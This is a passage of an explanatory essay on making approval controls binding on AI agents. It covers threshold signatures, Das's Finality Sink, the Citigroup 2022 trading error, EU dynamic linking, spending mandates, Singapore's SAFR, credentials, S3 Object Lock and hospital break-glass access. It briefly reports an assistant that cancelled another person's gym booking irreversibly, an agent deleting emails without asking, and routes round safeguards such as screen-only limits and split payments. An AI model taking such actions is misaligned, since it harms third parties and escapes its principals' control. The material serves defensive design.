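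**The check is small enough to verify.** Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a design error that opens an unwanted route does not show up in normal use, because people doing their ordinary work do not try that route. Inspectors therefore have to read the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little of it. The GCOS III operating system and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine in full, so declaring the whole operating system to be the check would not have helped.

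Testing a system by attacking it is less reliable than inspecting it. Anderson discusses "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computers to test their security. By 1972, every known attempt had succeeded, and Anderson argues that a failed attempt would not have shown whether the system was secure. Likewise, a refused test payment is evidence only that the route tested was blocked that day.

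### A guard or a missing ingredient

When a bank holds a transfer until a manager releases it, the bank already has everything it needs to pay: the money, the payee's account number and the software. Only a test in that software, called a guard, prevents the payment. If a programmer breaks the test or an intruder switches it off, the bank pays without approval.

In another kind of design, approval supplies something the requester needs and does not have. The manager's signature device works this way, because the agent cannot compute the signature itself. A two-of-three signature extends this to a group in which any two of three people can approve, so the firm can still pay its bills when the manager is on holiday.

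Suppose the bank accepts only orders signed with a secret key $s$. The firm splits this key into three shares, one each for the server on which the agent runs, the finance manager and the director. Any two of them can sign together, and none can sign alone. To make the shares, the firm picks a random number $r$ and uses the straight line

$$f(x) = s + r x \pmod q$$

where $q$ is a prime number and "mod $q$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$. The server gets $f(1)$, the manager $f(2)$ and the director $f(3)$. Two points determine a line, and so determine its value at $x = 0$, which is the key. One point does not.

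With $s = 11$, $r = 6$ and $q = 31$, the shares are 17, 23 and 29. The server and the manager could recover the key from $2 \times 17 - 23 = 11$, and the server and the director from $(3 \times 17 - 29)/2 = 11$. An agent with only the server's share can work out that $s + r$ leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 31, but any of the 31 possible keys satisfies this with a suitable $r$. In real use $q$ has dozens of digits, so there are far too many possible keys to guess the right one.

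If two holders actually combined their shares this way, the machine that did the sum would then have the whole key and could sign anything. Better schemes never assemble the key. In one family of schemes, the signature on a payment order $m$ is $H(m)^s$, where $H$ converts the order's exact content into an element of a mathematical group of size $q$. The server computes $H(m)^{f(1)}$, the manager's device computes $H(m)^{f(2)}$, and anyone can combine the results:

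$$\frac{\left(H(m)^{f(1)}\right)^2}{H(m)^{f(2)}} = H(m)^{2f(1)-f(2)} = H(m)^{s}$$

As with the manager's own device, the signature is valid for only one exact order, because any change to the order changes $H(m)$. If the manager refuses, the server's part can't produce a signature unless the director contributes. The firm also has to destroy the original key after splitting it, since anyone who kept a copy could sign alone.

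Whether a design withholds an ingredient depends on the party being considered. Approval is an ingredient the agent lacks, but for the bank it is only a guard, because the bank already has the money and its software just checks the signature before paying. A fault in that check, or a dishonest employee who can edit account balances, could move the money without any signature.

For some actions, approval can provide something that even the component carrying them out needs and would otherwise lack. Suppose a firm keeps its customer list encrypted on an export server, and the server receives the decryption key only after approval. Until then, the server cannot disclose a readable list, whatever its software does. The protection is weaker after the first approval, because the server may have kept a copy of the decrypted list.

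When an agent lacks something an action requires, an inspector has to trust less software. With the two-of-three signature, nobody needs to examine the agent's code to know that it cannot sign alone. The disadvantage is that people can lose their keys. If the manager and the director both lose their devices, the firm cannot pay anyone from this account until the bank accepts a new key. Somebody also has to protect the procedure for accepting new keys, because it is another way to gain the power to sign.

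### Das's Candidate Act and Finality Sink

The drafts by Das use both kinds of block. They start with the Candidate Act, a specific operation that an AI system has prepared but that has had no effect yet. For the payment, it would state the amount, payee, purpose and expiry time, and include a single-use number.

A separate component then checks the Candidate Act against the firm's rules, including any rule that a person must approve it. If the act passes, the component issues an authority that is valid only for that act, because the authority is tied to a digest, a short code computed from the act's exact content.

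The Finality Sink is the point where the act would take effect, here the bank's payment interface. It checks the authority again just before paying, and refuses if the digest differs or the authority has expired, has already been used or was meant for a different sink. The second check matters because circumstances can change after the first. In an example from Das, a system receives authority at 10:00, somebody revokes the system at 10:03, and the system presents the old authority at 10:04, which a sink with up-to-date information refuses.

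*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) adds that a gateway or firewall is a Finality Sink only if it controls the effect, so that nobody can complete the act without passing through it. Performing checks is not enough. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. Das concedes that the individual parts of the design are already known and claims only their particular combination as new.

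In the more advanced version, the sink lacks an ingredient it needs to complete the act, and the authority supplies it. *Computation Is Not Authority* gives several examples, including readable text and the signals that enable a system to write or transmit data. A sink that has only encrypted text does lack an ingredient, but an enabling signal looks more like a guard, because whoever controls the circuit can switch it on.

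The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's demand for a small check. In Das's fullest version, the first component examines an output's sources, verifies its factual claims and simulates the consequences of the act, and nobody could test all of that completely. The sink's check is short, but it will accept an act that the first component has authorised by mistake. Das acknowledges that a single compromised checking component can defeat the design, and recommends requiring agreement among several independent ones. Another open problem is that several agents could each stay within their limits while together causing an effect that exceeds them.

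Das has published software that demonstrates the basic version. It passed all 74 of its own tests, and the complete sequence took a median of about 0.3 milliseconds on one machine, excluding network delays and the time a person needs to decide. The software contains no AI model, uses no protected hardware, and has never connected to a real payment system or undergone penetration testing. The results show that the sequence can run quickly, but they are weak evidence that it would resist an attacker.

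The first version of this draft dates from August 2026, and the current one expires in March 2027 unless Das replaces it. Its appendix lists 32 Indian provisional patent applications and 11 international ones, filed between December 2025 and July 2026. The software's licence forbids commercial use without permission, and Das notes that commercial users of the design may also need a patent licence. If the patents are granted, a regulator that required this design could force firms to pay for it. A regulator could avoid this by requiring that actions be impossible without approval and letting firms choose how to achieve that.

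The disclaimer about legal sufficiency in Das correctly extends to the AI Act as a whole, since deploying the architecture does not establish compliance with the Act. For example, a Finality Sink would not fix the second hiring firm's problems with Article 14.

### What an honest claim has to specify

A vendor might tell the firm that its agent "cannot make unauthorised payments". The firm should ask for whom such a payment is impossible, through which interfaces, and on what assumptions. With the two-of-three signature, an honest answer could read as follows:

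Neither the agent nor anyone who controls its server can transfer money from the supplier account through the bank's payment interface unless the manager or the director has signed that exact transfer. This assumes that the bank checks signatures correctly and pays each signed order at most once, and never after it expires. It also assumes that no copy of the full key survives and that nobody else can use the manager's or the director's key share.

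This claim doesn't cover a bank employee who can edit balances, because the first sentence is only about the agent and whoever controls its server. It also doesn't cover the company card, or whether the person who signed had read the invoice. If the agent can use the card, the firm can still lose money even though the claim is true.

The assumptions deserve at least as much attention as the mechanism. Anderson's reference monitor depends on correct identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware, all of which someone has to provide separately. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that concentrating on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" may create false confidence in the system as a whole. Because the arithmetic of the two-of-three signature is sound, a thief would find it easier to steal the director's phone than to forge a signature.

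## Payments and trading: what an approval covers and which warnings can be dismissed

Trading firms apply both soft and hard blocks to their own staff's orders, often on the same screen. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business entered an order more than 7,000 times larger than intended and triggered 711 warnings, most of them soft and the rest hard. Two UK regulators later published detailed accounts of what each control stopped and what it let through.

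### Citigroup's mistaken sale

The trader wanted to sell US$58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for value, according to *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of conduct in financial markets. One unit was worth about US$7,684, so the order system created 349 share orders worth US$444 billion in total.

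One field on the screen normally showed the value of the basket. That morning its price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus one, and the field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

The order system then listed all 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with 18 lines visible at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without scrolling through the list. A second pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's figures follow the basket through Citigroup's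 systems:

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket by mistake | 349 | US$444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled some orders | 58 | US$248 billion |
| The trader clicked "OK" on the rest | 291 | US$196 billion |
| The trading system refused some orders on arrival | 7 | US$7 billion |
| The trading algorithm accepted the rest | 284 | US$189 billion |
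| Other controls suspended orders during the sale | 242 | US$163 billion |
| Exchanges completed sales before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | US$1.4 billion |

The Prudential Regulation Authority gives US$196 billion as the value of the orders in the trading system, while an FCA press statement gives US$189 billion as the value sent to the algorithm. The figures differ because the trading system blocked seven orders before the rest reached the algorithm.

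The mistake cost Citigroup US$48 million and could have cost much more. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only a small part of the basket when the trader noticed a strange position in a risk report and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. By then one European share index had fallen by just over 4%.

The staff who monitored trades did not catch it. One desk, which was covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. A separate team's software filtered out most of the alerts the team should have received, and the team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. These staff had the supervisory role that Baum and Laux call "on the loop", where an order continues if nobody reacts.

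### The missing hard block

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block that cancelled any basket above a total value, set at US$4 billion at the time. London had only a soft block on the total, at US$100 million. The soft block triggered, but because price data was missing, it displayed a warning that the software could not find the basket's value. The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it. The FCA concluded that the New York block would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added that block in London 11 days after the error.

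London's hard blocks applied to each share order separately, with limits of US$2 billion and 200 million shares. A basket of 349 orders just under US$2 billion each would have totalled almost US$700 billion without any order exceeding the value limit. Splitting the EUR 8,500 invoice into two transfers avoids a per-transfer limit in the same way.

The London desk also had a hard block that compared the size of each order with the number of that company's shares traded on a normal day, but it covered only orders sent straight to an exchange. Orders sent through the algorithm went through a soft version of the same check. According to the FCA, the hard version would also have cancelled every order in the basket. Citigroup therefore already had two suitable blocks, one on another desk and one for orders sent by another route.

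Citigroup still had reason to let traders dismiss some warnings. The US$4 billion limit is about 70 times the intended sale, so it would not have stopped the basket if the trader had typed one extra zero and ordered US$580 million. A hard limit of US$100 million would have caught that error but also stopped genuine large sales. A soft block makes sense between those two limits, where a large order may be a mistake or exactly what the client wants. Citigroup could also have required a second person to release baskets of that size, which would have made the block hard for the trader but added some delay.

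Both regulators criticise the design of this pop-up, and a better design might have helped. But the trader also clicked "OK" on the second pop-up, which showed the correct total in a short table. We can't infer from this incident how often soft blocks work, because traders may have cancelled many other mistaken orders after a warning, and the notices don't include a count of those.

Hard blocks can also cause losses. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange did not accept single orders above EUR 20 million and rejected both halves. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted it, and a purchase of 2 million shares reached the closing auction in time. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed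 up the price, and Citigroup lost US$2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked as designed, but its software could not link the two orders.

### A duty to prevent errors

Citigroup's London business was already legally required to have something like the New York block. The Prudential Regulation Authority's rules require a firm to have effective systems, with appropriate limits, that "prevent the sending of erroneous orders". The regulator had also repeatedly raised weaknesses in the firm's controls since 2018. A duty to refuse erroneous orders is the strictest kind, but for years it did not lead to a limit on the total value of a basket in London.

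The FCA fined Citigroup's London business £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority, the authority's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The fines are much larger than California's $500 per violation, but they came two years after the error.

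The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow an order from one system to the next. Sending a deliberately absurd basket through a copy of the whole chain would have revealed earlier that no control in the London order system would block the entire basket.

The authority also describes a limit that traders could change themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made 985 changes to a maximum order value in another Citigroup system without the approval that the firm's policy required. Nothing in the system enforced that requirement. A limit that refuses every order above it is still a soft block for a trader who can raise it.

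An AI agent that sends requests straight to the server, bypassing the screen, may never receive a soft block's warning. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne whose assistant, running on OpenClaw, found that it could book gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, which was possible because the booking server did not check who was cancelling whose place. The assistant could not undo the cancellation. The commentary warns of the same weakness at brokers that show order limits on the screen but do not enforce them on the server. If Citigroup's warnings had existed only on the trader's screen, an agent connected to the server behind it could have sent all US$444 billion.

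### Approval for one exact payment

A limit on payment size does not stop a payment of an ordinary amount from going to the wrong account. Banks faced this problem well before AI agents. *Trust Boundary of SaaS Will Include Customers' AI Agents* traces it to malicious programs of about 2008 to 2013, such as Zeus and SpyEye, which operated inside the customer's browser after login. Identity checks at login did not stop these programs, because the real customer had logged in. Among other measures, banks began asking customers to approve individual transactions. An AI agent working inside a customer's logged-in session has the same access as one of those programs, even if it is not malicious.

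EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means that payers must prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as their phone and a fingerprint. For payments made at a distance, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires dynamic linking, which makes the authentication a bound approval, valid only for one exact payment.

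Article 5, which the UK's copy reproduces in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, sets four conditions. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to. Any change to either must invalidate the code.

For the EUR 8,500 transfer, this could work as follows. The agent submits the order, and the bank sends the amount and the supplier's account number to the finance manager's phone. The manager reads them and approves with a fingerprint. The phone then uses a secret key $k$, which the bank also has, to compute a code

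$$c = F_k(\text{EUR } 8{,}500,\ \text{supplier's account},\ n)$$

where $n$ is a number used only once and $F_k$ is a function whose results nobody can predict without the key. Before paying, the bank computes the code again from the order it is about to carry out, and pays only if the two codes match. If anyone has changed the amount or the account in the meantime, the codes differ and the bank refuses.

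The regulation does not prescribe this method. Its fourth recital, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that answers questions about these rules, has confirmed that the payer's device does not have to compute the code. If the bank's server computes it after receiving the manager's approval, the agent still cannot change the payment unnoticed. However, this protection depends on the server producing codes only for approvals that came from the manager.

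Article 5 requires the bank to refuse a payment if the amount has changed since approval. An inspector can test this by changing the amount of an approved payment and seeing whether the bank still pays. Like the bank's release rule, this protection fails if the agent can read the manager's one-time passwords.

### Details an approval can leave open

How much an approval rules out depends on which details it contains. According to the European Banking Authority, the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, though a bank can use the account number. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, an article on corporate finance, warns about agents that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. If an approval contains only the supplier's name, such an agent could later change the account listed under that name. If the code included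 the account number, that change would not redirect the payment. The article reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

The rule leaves a subtler gap when a firm pays many invoices at once, as firms often do. Banks have asked how to apply it to a file with thousands of account numbers. Article 5(3)(b), as the European Banking Authority quotes it, ties the code for a batch to the total amount and the specified payees. Suppose the manager approves a batch with EUR 8,500 for one supplier and EUR 1,500 for another. If someone swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code tied only to those would still be valid. The bank can prevent this by computing the code from the whole file, including the amount for each payee.

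An online grocer may not know the final price of an order until it has weighed the vegetables. The European Banking Federation, which represents banks, asked the European Banking Authority about card payments whose final amount may differ from the one the customer authenticated. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, says that asking customers to authenticate again loses merchants sales, and argues for some tolerance in the amount.

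The association's argument is reasonable for shops, where the customer chose the goods and usually accepts a small difference. A tolerance is riskier for an agent that makes many payments, because it could use the whole margin every time. With a 10% tolerance, for example, a manager who approves EUR 8,500 is in effect approving up to EUR 9,350, so the phone should display the higher figure.

Agents also make it more likely that a transaction changes between approval and execution. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist and consultant, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery with a face scan. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky wants the system to void the approval if the terms "change materially" and to ask the employee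 again. Article 5 is stricter about the amount and payee, because any change to either voids the code, but a new delivery address would not void it. A system that tied the approval to the full order would detect the new address.

### Exemptions and fraud figures

The regulation allows banks to skip strong authentication for several kinds of payment. These include remote payments of up to EUR 30 within a cumulative limit, later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, payments to payees on a list of trusted recipients, and payments that the provider's own analysis rates as low-risk. Banks may also skip it for companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems, if the national authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. The firm's EUR 8,500 transfer could fall under this last exemption. Dynamic linking applies only where the bank applies strong authentication,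 so the law may not guarantee that the manager's approval is tied to the amount and payee. The firm should ask its bank whether it is.

Strong authentication appears to reduce the fraud it targets. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and European Central Bank (ECB) announcement *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) describes it as still effective, especially for card payments. Plenitude Consulting's summary, *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), adds that card payments are far less vulnerable when banks apply it. Banks exempt payments they consider safe, so comparing payments with and without authentication does not isolate its effect. But these exemptions should make the exempt payments look better, so a lower fraud rate among authenticated payments would be fairly strong evidence for the rule.

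The law firm A&O Shearman suggests in *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report on payment fraud* that fraudsters may also be exploiting the exemptions. It notes that cards account for more fraudulent payments than other methods do.

Total payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from EUR 3.5 billion in 2023 to EUR 4.2 billion in 2024, but stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments. The EBA and the ECB report growth in fraud where criminals manipulate the payer into making the payment, which strong authentication was not designed for. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* puts 2024 losses on credit transfers at EUR 2.2 billion. Customers bore about 85% of that, or almost EUR 1.9 billion, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying.

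The firm's finance manager could lose EUR 8,500 to fraud without any technical failure. A criminal posing as the supplier emails an invoice with a new account number. The agent matches the invoice to a real order and prepares the transfer. The manager's phone shows the correct amount and the criminal's account number, and the manager approves the transfer. The code is valid, and the bank pays exactly what the manager approved. The payment could not have gone through without the manager's approval, but the criminal obtained it by deception.

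The firm may then find it harder to get the money back from its bank than if somebody had stolen the manager's phone, because the manager authorised the payment. *Trust Boundary of SaaS* notes that a UK reimbursement rule of 2024 moved losses from this kind of fraud onto banks, which then paid for more defences. Such a rule gives the bank a reason to look for signs of deception before it pays, even though an approval obtained by deception is no less valid than before.

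A sound approval can also go out of date before the bank acts on it. Muro, in *After ‘Allow’*, describes a supplier payment of US$42,000 that passes every check. Three minutes later, the firm places the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that, the queued payment reaches execution. The amount and payee have not changed, so a code tied to them would still be valid. A short time limit helps only if it expires before the payment is executed. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example of a suitable limit, which is about how long Muro's payment takes to reach execution. Having the enforcement point recheck the supplier's status immediately before paying, as Das proposes for the Finality Sink, is more reliable.

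### Approving limits in advance

Asking the manager to approve each payment defeats part of the purpose of an agent that is supposed to work overnight. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks points out in *When the buyer is an algorithm* that one-time codes and fingerprint prompts assume a person is present. It expects payments by agents to rely on signed mandates, which are digital statements of what a person has authorised an agent to do. Others can verify these mandates hours or days later. Several specifications for payments by agents are in development, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

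In a simple version, the finance manager signs a mandate on Friday that allows the agent to pay three named suppliers at listed account numbers, up to EUR 10,000 per payment and EUR 40,000 in total, until the end of the month. The agent attaches the mandate to each payment order. The bank verifies the manager's signature, checks the order against the limits and keeps a running total of payments. The agent can then pay the EUR 8,500 invoice on Sunday night while the manager is asleep.

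This changes the property that the bank enforces. A bound approval $k$ covers a single action, so the bank checks that $a = a_k$. A mandate covers a set of actions $M_k$ and a budget $B_k$. If $x_a$ is the amount of payment $a$, and $S_k(t)$ is what the agent has already spent under the mandate, the bank pays at time $t$ only if

$$a \in M_k \quad\text{and}\quad S_k(t) + x_a \le B_k$$

A monitor of the kind Schneider describes can enforce this if it keeps a running total. With EUR 34,000 already spent, for example, the EUR 8,500 invoice would bring the total to EUR 42,500, and the bank would refuse the payment even though it is under EUR 10,000.

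The manager has approved the limits but has never seen the EUR 8,500 invoice. If the supplier sends the same invoice twice, the agent may pay it twice, and the bank will accept both payments. A vendor could truthfully claim that the agent cannot pay without the manager's approval, as long as "approval" includes a mandate signed days earlier. It would be clearer to say that the agent can send at most EUR 40,000 to three known suppliers if the bank and the signature work as intended. That may be a reasonable risk for routine bills.

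The budget is essential because a limit on each payment doesn't cap total spending. *Trust Boundary of SaaS* mentions Meow, a company that lets businesses run bank accounts through AI agents with a limit on each transaction. A limit of EUR 10,000 per payment would by itself allow an agent making one payment a minute to spend EUR 600,000 in an hour. Citigroup's London desk made a similar mistake when it limited each share order but not the basket as a whole. The budget also has to cover all of a firm's mandates together, because four agents with EUR 40,000 each can spend EUR 160,000.

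A mandate can contain only conditions that the bank's software can check. The manager can restrict the agent to listed accounts and amounts, but an instruction to pay only for goods that arrive in good condition depends on someone reporting that they did. If the agent makes that report, the condition does not restrict the agent. Before each payment, the bank also has to check whether the manager has withdrawn the mandate.

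The bank must also know which program is presenting the mandate. The manager's signature proves what the manager authorised, but another program could obtain a copy and present it. One remedy is to name in the mandate a cryptographic key that only the authorised agent can use, and require the agent to sign each order with it. Thoughtworks describes agent identity as unresolved across the emerging specifications.

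Such mandates are also hard to reconcile with EU law. When a payment requires strong authentication with dynamic linking, the authentication code must be specific to an amount the payer has agreed to. The manager cannot agree on Friday to an amount the agent will choose on Sunday, so the agent's payment would need an exemption or a fresh approval.

According to *Trust Boundary of SaaS*, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for purchases by agents in 2025, and American Express followed in April 2026 with a liability commitment covering such purchases. A promise of compensation for mistaken purchases can matter more to a customer than a block, especially when the amounts are small. But it does not prevent the mistake, and it may be of little use if the purchase had effects that money cannot repair.

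### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, joined MAS in publishing it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR places a check between an agent's decision and its execution.

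The paper creates no new legal duty. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what future guidance will contain. MAS is separately finalising guidelines on managing AI risk, and told parliament on 5 August that these will cover AI agents. PYMNTS describes the guidelines as based on principles instead of fixed technical rules.

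The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes how the check works in *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Each proposed action comes with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system first verifies that the action comes from a registered agent. It then retrieves the applicable rules, which may come from law, the bank's policies or a customer's mandate, and compares the action with them. The check has four possible outcomes, and a tamper-evident log records the decision.

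Suppose a bank in Singapore applied SAFR to the firm's agent. The bank could deny a payment from an unregistered agent. If the firm's agent tried to pay a new supplier, the bank could escalate the payment, which would then wait for a person's approval. A payment within the manager's mandate could execute automatically. The fourth outcome, "observe", lets the action go ahead but flags it for monitoring.

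Only escalation makes a payment wait for a person. "Observe" is closer to logging, because the money may have left before anyone reads the flag. Depending on the rules it writes, a bank could adopt SAFR in full and still have a person approve almost none of its agents' payments. MAS partly intended this, since it developed the framework for agents that act faster than people can practically oversee. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports uses that include agents making routine payments within predefined mandates.

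The strength of the check also depends on where the bank installs it. According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces the record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. An agent with the check built in could fail to produce a record, just as Yue's agent failed to ask before deleting emails, so the payment system would have to refuse any order that arrives without a valid SAFR decision. A gateway doesn't rely on the agent in this way, provided the agent has no other way to reach the payment system.

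## Computer access: where the check sits and who can lift it

An agent's credentials largely determine whether it has another way to reach a system. A credential is something a person or program presents to gain access, such as a password, key file or temporary token. The receiving system checks the credential's permissions, then carries out the request or refuses it.

Suppose the invoice firm keeps its suppliers' names and account numbers in a database. Under the handbook, the agent may read the database, but only the finance manager may change it. If the engineer who connected the agent gave it the administrator's password, the database will accept a new account number from the agent. If the engineer instead gave it a read-only login, the database will refuse the change whatever the model produces.

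Temporary rules work the same way. Many firms declare a freeze at busy times, during which nobody may change important systems. The firm might freeze its supplier database for the last week of the year and tell the agent about the freeze. If the agent's login can still write to the database, the freeze is only an instruction. An administrator can make it binding on the agent by removing that login's write permission for the week.

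A read-only login does little to restrict an agent that can open a folder where somebody saved the administrator's password.

### Whose permission the agent uses

A valid credential may not show that a request is allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that request is permitted. Suppose a trainee asks the firm's agent for the salary list. The trainee cannot open the file, but the agent uses the personnel director's login, so the file server sends the list. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary acts with authority that the requester lacks.

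Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it, and checking whose authority the agent is using and for what task. In a well-designed system, permissions can only narrow as one party passes them to the next. If the finance manager lets the agent pay bills up to EUR 5,000, the agent cannot give a second agent a limit of EUR 10,000.

They conclude that few documented deployments reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. They also say that limiting the combined effect of many actions is a main unresolved problem. An agent with permission to read any one customer record can copy the whole customer list one record at a time, just as an agent with a limit on each payment but no total budget can keep spending.

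The number of tools that agents can use is growing quickly, and many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI systems and outside software. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a rising share of them take actions. They also cite research showing that the programs offering these tools often have broad access to the computer they run on. A tool that only needs to rename invoices may therefore have permission to delete them, and a person who approves its installation may not realise this.

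### A lock that the owner cannot open

Amazon's storage service, S3, has a feature that shows how much a block depends on who is asking. Object Lock prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a stored file for a set time. The customer chooses between two modes. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* gives the details, which also cover a separate "legal hold" with no end date:

| Type of lock | Who can lift it early | When it ends by itself |
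|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Any user with a special bypass permission | On the chosen date |
| Compliance mode | Nobody, short of deleting the whole AWS account | On the chosen date |
| Legal hold | Any user with permission to place or remove holds | Never |

Suppose the firm stores its payment approvals in S3, locked for seven years in governance mode. The agent's credential lets it add and delete files but does not include the bypass permission. If the agent tries to permanently delete a locked approval, S3 rejects the request. This is a hard block for the agent, because nothing it can do with that credential changes the result.

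A storage administrator who has the bypass permission can delete the same file despite the lock, but the request must include a line that explicitly asks to bypass it. This requirement could stop a careless script from deleting the file, but it offers little protection in the S3 web console, which adds the line automatically. AWS warns that a deletion by a privileged user there will succeed. If the firm gives the agent the administrator's credential, the agent can bypass the lock in the same way.

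In compliance mode, S3 also blocks the administrator and even the root user, the account's most powerful login. Nobody can shorten the retention period or switch the file to governance mode. This would protect the firm's payment records against an agent with excessive permissions, an intruder with the administrator's password, or a director who wants to destroy evidence. An outside firm has assessed Object Lock for use under US rules that require financial companies to keep certain records unaltered.

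Compliance mode has no approval step. The file becomes deletable when the date arrives, whether or not anyone has reviewed it, and before then even a unanimous board cannot delete it on its own. This mode therefore suits records that the firm must keep in any circumstances, but not records that the firm wants to be able to delete after careful review.

The disadvantage appears when somebody makes a mistake. If an employee means to lock a test file for ten days but enters ten years, the firm has to store it for ten years. That may cost only a few euros for one file but a great deal for a large archive. The mistake is worse if the locked file contains personal data the firm should never have collected. A customer may have a legal right to have the data erased, but the firm can erase it only by deleting the AWS account and everything else in it.

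AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first. A customer can also set a maximum retention period, so that S3 rejects longer locks. Any user with permission to set retention periods can also extend them, so an agent with that permission could lock thousands of files for decades by mistake, and in compliance mode no one could undo it. The firm should restrict permission to place such locks as carefully as permission to delete files.

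Object Lock also applies only to individual versions of a file, so someone can still upload a new version under the same name. When someone sends an ordinary delete request, which doesn't specify a version, S3 returns a success message and adds a marker that makes the file appear deleted, but it keeps the locked version. An accountant who looks for the approval in the usual place may therefore not find it.

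Compliance mode's guarantee covers only the customer's own users. Amazon runs the software that checks the date, so the customer has to trust that software and the staff who maintain it.

### Emergency access in hospitals

A lock like compliance mode would be dangerous on a patient's medical record. If an unconscious patient arrives at night, a doctor who has never treated them may need their record within minutes. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis from Norway, explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit into strict access rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass those rules in a crisis.

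Hospitals usually handle this with "break-glass" access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) describes the usual design. The doctor sees a warning that they lack permission and are about to override the patient's security. They enter a name, a password and a reason, and the record opens. The access is temporary and attributed to a named user, and it can be audited later.

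This is a soft block that leaves a record. The person who wants access also grants it, and the safeguard is the prospect of a colleague asking questions afterwards. A stricter hospital could require a second person to agree, which would make it a hard block for the doctor but could take time the patient doesn't have.

According to Preuveneers and Joosen, the researcher Dean Povey made an early case for such overrides, arguing that organisations can never write access rules that cover every situation. He proposed letting users exceed their permissions if the system could reverse the effects. This could work for a mistaken change to a prescription list, if someone notices before a nurse acts on it. It cannot work for reading, because an employee who has read a neighbour's diagnosis will still know it.

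In one of their Belgian examples, an ordinary task can require an emergency procedure. A family doctor works at an out-of-hours centre one day every eight weeks. If the doctor later wants to discuss a patient with the patient's usual doctor, they have to break the glass to open their own report, because they are no longer on duty. Nobody's life is at risk, and the doctor has a good reason to look.

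Cases like this can become common. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic record system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found that staff used the exceptions too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to be exceptional. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

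A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives approximate figures from a Norwegian study of access control. Staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users did this. The figures are second-hand and may not describe the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied, but the pattern appears similar.

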